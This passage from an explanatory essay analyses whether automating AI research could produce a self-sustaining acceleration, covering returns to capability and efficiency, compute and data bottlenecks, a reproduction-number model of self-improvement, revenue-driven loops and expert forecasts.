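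Tadepalli's own model doesn't assume full automation, and it separates capability, which determines which research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, which determines how much of that work a fixed number of chips can do. Running more copies of an AI doesn't let it do a task beyond its ability. In simpler models, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, which would imply that some number of first-year students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

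AI's capability and efficiency must both improve fast enough to keep pace with the growing difficulty of research, so each has its own return, and both returns must exceed 1. If capability stops improving, people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do. New capability lets AI attempt more tasks, but without better efficiency it has to divide the same chips among them.

- **Efficiency:** the amount of AI work from the same chips grew about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff grew about 2.4-fold. The return is 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07 in logarithms.
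- **Capability:** Tadepalli estimates this from METR's time horizon and the lengths of METR's tasks. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The return is 3.45.

Efficiency is the tighter limit, and the margin is tiny compared with the uncertainty range of 0.45 to 2.52. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. The capability estimate may also be optimistic, since METR's tasks are tidier than much real research.

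### Shortages that could stop the loop

Automated researchers still have to test their ideas, and the number of chips available for experiments could limit their progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. If researchers and experiments can't substitute for each other at all, ten times as many automated researchers with the same chips would discover no more than before.

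The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far one can replace the other. As Chan and colleagues report the result, an explosion isn't possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. But if small experiments predict the results of large ones well enough, the limit is much weaker. Scaling laws already allow some such predictions, and automated researchers might find better ones. According to Tadepalli, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put the return to research between 1 and 4, but even a return of 4 would not settle whether experiments limit the loop.

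Some methods also pay off only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for transformers. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If training compute, T, stays at 10, improving the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving them further, from 10 to 1,000, adds nothing. One reply is that researchers may have found methods for large models because they expected to have more compute every year. With fixed compute, they would have a reason to look for methods that work in smaller training runs, as university laboratories do now. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about how research would change under conditions that leading laboratories haven't faced.

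Training text may also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In programming and mathematics, developers have relied on reinforcement learning instead. AI research suits this approach because an agent can change a training program and measure the effect. The same loop would run more slowly in biology, which often requires laboratory work.

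### What kernels and sparser models can add

Some improvements have a low ceiling, however much research effort goes into them. If a kernel uses 50% of a chip's capacity, no rewrite can make it more than twice as fast. By the calibration above, doubling the efficiency of the whole training process would add about 4.5 ECI points, a little over three months of progress at the recent rate, and would leave the chip with no unused capacity.

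Agents may also find the easy improvements and then stall. METR tested agents on speeding up the training of a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Spending on human researchers kept producing gains. The agents' results came from a single run, and newer models may get further.

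Gains from sparser models have a similar limit. Where Tian and colleagues' formula gives a sevenfold saving in training compute, extra experts could at most double it, to about 14-fold, no matter how many are added. Larger savings would require larger training budgets, which a self-sustaining acceleration can't rely on.

Better kernels and sparser models both affect running efficiency, the tighter limit in Tadepalli's model. If each doubled the AI work that a fixed number of chips could do, together they would provide a 4-fold gain, equal to about 18 months of the growth he estimates. To sustain an acceleration, researchers would have to keep finding gains of that size.

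Narrow gains could let AI contribute more to AI research, but they would be less useful elsewhere. A program can easily check whether a kernel is faster or a model has a lower loss, so AI could become very good at this work while improving little at tasks that are harder to judge. The self-improvement loop needs only the skills that improve AI, so efficiency could accelerate with little effect on the wider economy. If those skills produce only better kernels and similar optimizations, however, the loop will stop when those optimizations reach their limits. To continue, AI would also have to find new architectures or training methods, which are slower and more expensive to test fairly.

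### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses an idea similar to the reproduction number of a disease, which is the number of people one infected person infects. He asks how much further improvement one improvement in AI research causes:

reproduction number = χ × a / σ

In the ratio aχ/σ, a is the gain in research productivity from better AI, χ is the share of that gain that reaches the next system, and σ is the rate at which progress gets harder. With a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, the ratio is 0.75, so the effect of each improvement fades. If better testing and faster adoption raised χ to 0.8, the ratio would be 1.2, and the effects would grow from one development cycle to the next.

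More money, chips or staff can speed up research without changing the reproduction number. A rich laboratory with a reproduction number of 0.6 may therefore improve faster than a poor one at 1.2. The slope of a benchmark score doesn't show whether progress comes from rapid spending or self-amplification, particularly when the number is just above 1 and amplification is slow. This is another reason METR's estimate of faster progress doesn't settle whether the number is above 1.

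The pace of acceleration also depends on the time between generations. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month development cycle, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months, however much research the laboratory does in between. Chan and colleagues note that long training runs currently take three months or more, though developers can improve an existing model without repeating pretraining.

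Amplification may also end. In Burtsev's model, problems get harder as researchers approach the limit of what current methods can achieve, until the reproduction number falls below 1 again. A new kind of architecture could raise the limit and restart the process. His simulated dates for such episodes are illustrative because nobody has measured a, χ or σ.

Improvements at one laboratory can also lead to improvements at another. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory alone is below the threshold of 1, but together they reach 1.1. A study of only one laboratory could miss that the two together exceed the threshold.

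### The loop through revenue and chips

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed supply of chips, but better models also earn money, which developers can spend on more chips and data. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues (2026) analyze such loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Cunningham and colleagues' version adds the strength of these financial loops to that of the software loop, and the total can exceed 1 even when the software loop's strength alone can't.

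With the software loop at 0.56, the other loops would have to provide 0.44. Spending on training compute could provide all of this if each ECI point raised that spending by about 7%. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, which is also about 7% per ECI point if the index rises 15 points a year. But better models aren't the only cause of revenue growth, and developers get much of their money from investors rather than customers, so the comparison shows only that this loop could be strong enough to matter.

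It is also slower than the software loop, because companies need years to build chip factories and data centers. Public opposition can delay construction further. Local opposition stopped at least 20 data center projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to a count cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If spending has to grow faster than the economy, investors will eventually be unable to afford more.

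### Forecasts and their conditions

Most forecasts concern automated AI research rather than self-sustaining acceleration, and a forecaster could be right about one and wrong about the other. A METR survey from August 2025 came closer to asking about acceleration. The median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%. The question allowed growth in chips to contribute, so even a tripling would not prove that the acceleration sustained itself.

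Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more confident about automation. In May 2026 he gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. ABC News reports that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though the company says the decision whether to proceed with rapid self-improvement must depend on preserving human control and on democratic choices.

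A panel of 205 experts expects a much slower path to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Burtsev cites the panel's median date of 2050, with a middle range from 2039 to 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. This forecast doesn't directly contradict Clark's, because AI could automate its own research well before it has such broad abilities.

Chan and colleagues say some tentative extrapolations point to AI doing months-long research projects by mid-2028. Whether this happens depends heavily on how quickly METR's time horizon doubles. Starting from about 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling every three months would give nearly four years of full-time work by mid-2028, while a doubling every seven months would give about five weeks. In both cases, the AI would succeed only half the time on tasks like those METR uses.
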